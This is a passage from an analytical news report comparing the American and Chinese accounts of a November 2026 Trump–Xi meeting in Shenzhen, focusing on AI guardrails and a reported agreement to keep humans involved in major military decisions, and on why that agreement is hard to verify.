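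BigGo's report also goes further than the remarks it quotes. The headline says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, and the article says they agreed to "establish" them, but Trump described only a shared opinion that guardrails would be good to have. The leaders could hold that opinion without drafting any rules, especially if they haven't discussed what the rules would be. BigGo similarly reports an agreement to maintain the trade truce, but two days later Reuters still expected the extension to wait until December.

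Trump made a somewhat stronger claim to Fox News. He said that he and Xi both supported safety regulations for AI and would work together on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl and News Made Clear. In these reports, he did not name any rule, any official responsible for the work or any date for finishing it.

It isn't entirely clear when Trump spoke of "reasonable rules". The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes a live Fox interview that he gave from Shenzhen on the evening of 18 November, Washington time. It was already the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen, and he hadn't yet had his formal meeting with Xi. If he made the remark in that interview, he wasn't reporting a result of the meeting. A later interview seems more likely, because the Dutch story appeared almost a day after the Fox interview, and in it Trump recalls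 what he and Xi had discussed in Shenzhen.

Trump's promise to work with Xi reversed his position from seven weeks earlier. On 29 September he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). But in May he had told Fox that "we want to have some guardrails". He has gone back and forth all year, so his November remarks are weak evidence of what he will want in December.

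Trump's statements on 19 November are easier to reconcile. Asked about working with Democrats on AI rules at home, he said he wouldn't veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, News Made Clear reported. He may accept cheap rules and reject expensive ones. "Minimum guardrails" could then mean a promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which Bessent had proposed in May, or an exchange of testing methods, but probably not anything that would stop a company from training its next model.

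### The military agreement

Bessent made the most specific claim about the meeting. He told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China, that the two presidents had agreed on a principle that humans would "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. According to AsiaOne, he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen, so he was in a good position to know. He also had a reason to present the trip favorably, since it produced few concrete gains. The American accounts also differ on some details. Trump told Fox that he and Xi hadn't talked extensively about Nvidia or its former chief executive, which suggests that the subject came up briefly. Bessent said the spying allegations didn't come up in their meeting.

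The Chinese readout doesn't mention military AI. It also leaves out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, which were among the two countries' main disputes, so the omission isn't a denial. A Chinese official might also say that Xi's sentence about human control covers weapons. But in September the Americans had also reported Xi's agreement on the term "super intelligence" without Chinese confirmation. Unless Beijing has confirmed the military agreement elsewhere, Bessent is the only source for it.

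### The two accounts compared

| Claim | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The presidents discussed AI | Yes (Trump) | Yes |
| The two countries should work together on AI safety | Yes (Trump, to Fox) | Yes, as Xi's view |
| AI must always remain under human control | Only for military decisions (Bessent, to CNBC) | Yes, as Xi's view |
| There should be at least minimum guardrails | Yes, as a shared view (Trump, to NBC) | Not mentioned |
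| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Yes, as an agreement (Bessent, to CNBC) | Not mentioned |
| The two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship | Not in the reported remarks | Yes, as an agreement |

Only the first two claims have clear support from both governments. Bessent's agreement on military AI is missing from the Chinese account, and the action plan is missing from the reported American remarks.

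The comparison between the two governments' accounts of Shenzhen is uneven because the Chinese government published a written text and the Americans mostly gave interviews. After Xi's visit in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) provided an official list of results to compare with Beijing's. The White House doesn't appear to have published a similar fact sheet for Shenzhen.

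One joint text came out of the day, a "Declaration Toward Peace" that Trump, Xi and Putin released after their three-way meeting. Analysts described the declaration to Reuters as vague. The agreements from that meeting concerned energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### What the military agreement would cover

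Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview. The broadest was that humans would take part in "any" military decision made by AI. He also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

The broadest version would be hard for either navy to accept. American warships carry a gun called the Phalanx that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. If humans had to take part in every decision, the navy would have to turn this function off. The narrower versions would allow it, since shooting down one missile isn't a major operation. Those versions are probably closer to what the presidents meant, if they discussed the details at all.

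What the agreement covers then depends largely on the word "major". An invasion or a large missile strike would surely count. It is less clear whether a drone attack on a single ship or a cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity would count. In the same interview, Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models to carry out cyberattacks, but he didn't say whether the agreement applied to such attacks.

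"Involved" is also a weak word. If an AI system proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each one after ten seconds, the officer has been involved in every decision, but the software has effectively chosen the targets. The version about launching an operation is weaker still, because a general could order an attack and then let the drones choose their own targets for a week.

The agreement would still go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. A rule for all major operations would also cover conventional war, where armies are much more likely to use AI.

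Both countries had already taken positions close to this one. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Bessent's claim is more believable because Xi could have agreed without changing Chinese policy, but this also means the agreement may not change much.

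Nothing Bessent described would restrict the development of AI, even by the armed forces. Either military could build a far more capable system and still comply, as long as a person made the decision to attack. The agreement would also do little about an AI system that acted against its operators' wishes, because it is a rule for commanders and works only while they control their machines.

### Why the agreement is hard to check

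By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is harder to check whether a human has to approve an attack than to count missiles in silos, because approval depends on software and an army's procedures, which don't show up in satellite photographs. A drone that waits for permission looks exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to remove the permission step with a software update.

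Inspectors could in principle examine the software and the records of who approved each attack. But both are part of the command systems that armed forces guard most closely, because an enemy who understood them could jam them or feed them false data. The inspected government would also keep the records and could alter them. Even accurate records would show only that someone had pressed a button, not whether that person had thought about the decision.

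The temptation to cheat would be greatest during a war. A drone that needs its operator's permission is useless if the enemy jams the radio link between them, while an autonomous drone can carry on. A side that was losing for this reason might well abandon the rule, and its opponent might not find out until much later.

An agreement that nobody can check may still be useful. Each president has his own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war on his behalf, so both have some incentive to comply whatever the other does. They lack that incentive in the race to build stronger models, where each side fears falling behind if it stops. The incentive to comply is strongest for the decision to go to war and weakest for fast decisions on the battlefield, where waiting for a human can mean losing.

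The two militaries could also make the promise more believable without full inspections. They could publish their rules on who must approve an attack, or explain them to each other in the crisis communication talks they agreed on in September. They could start by defining "major military operation" in writing, because without a definition either side could break the agreement and deny it.

### Reactions to the meeting

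The analysts Reuters interviewed mostly talked about trade, Taiwan and the balance of power. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan thought Xi had achieved his goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the United States had "gained nothing" strategically.

At the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, Even Rogers Pay was more positive. She accepted that the meeting might look like a "holding pattern" compared with earlier summits, but called it a significant step so soon after the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal.

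The AI results fit either view. Trump and Xi kept discussing AI in a difficult month, which supports Pay's view. They also left the guardrails undefined, so discussing them required no concessions, which fits Kuo's interpretation.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to fulfil its side of a promise step by step rather than "all at once". Reuters found some support for this in trade, where China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Outsiders can track soybean purchases against the pledge, but the presidents' reported statements on AI contain no quantity or deadline, so it would be difficult to tell whether either country was falling behind.

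None of the analysts in the Reuters article discussed a ban on superintelligence, and the article includes no response from Stop The AI Race or its allies.

The two countries continued to compete over AI. The new American chip restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting, and Reuters reported that Washington was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such measures. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition, and he may be right, because neither country has to give up any technology to keep a human in charge of its attacks. Rules that slowed the labs down, however, would conflict directly with his argument for keeping the American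 lead.

Also that week, a House committee report called for restrictions on investment in the Chinese aerospace industry, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington could strain the improved relationship.

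### Plans for the Miami meeting

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to dominate, because the two governments still have to extend the truce and settle the tariff cuts they proposed in September. American officials said before the Shenzhen trip that they wouldn't announce those cuts there.

Expectations are low. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view". Shen didn't expect "very big progress" and thought the meeting would be about stability, "and that's enough".

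The reported plans for Miami don't include AI, though the presidents could still raise it, as they did in Shenzhen. The military agreement would be the easiest part to build on, because Bessent has already described it in public and both governments could probably sign a short statement without changing how their forces operate. If Beijing confirmed the agreement in its own words, the public would no longer have to rely on Bessent's account alone. The minimum guardrails would take more work, because Trump and Xi would first have to decide what those guardrails are.
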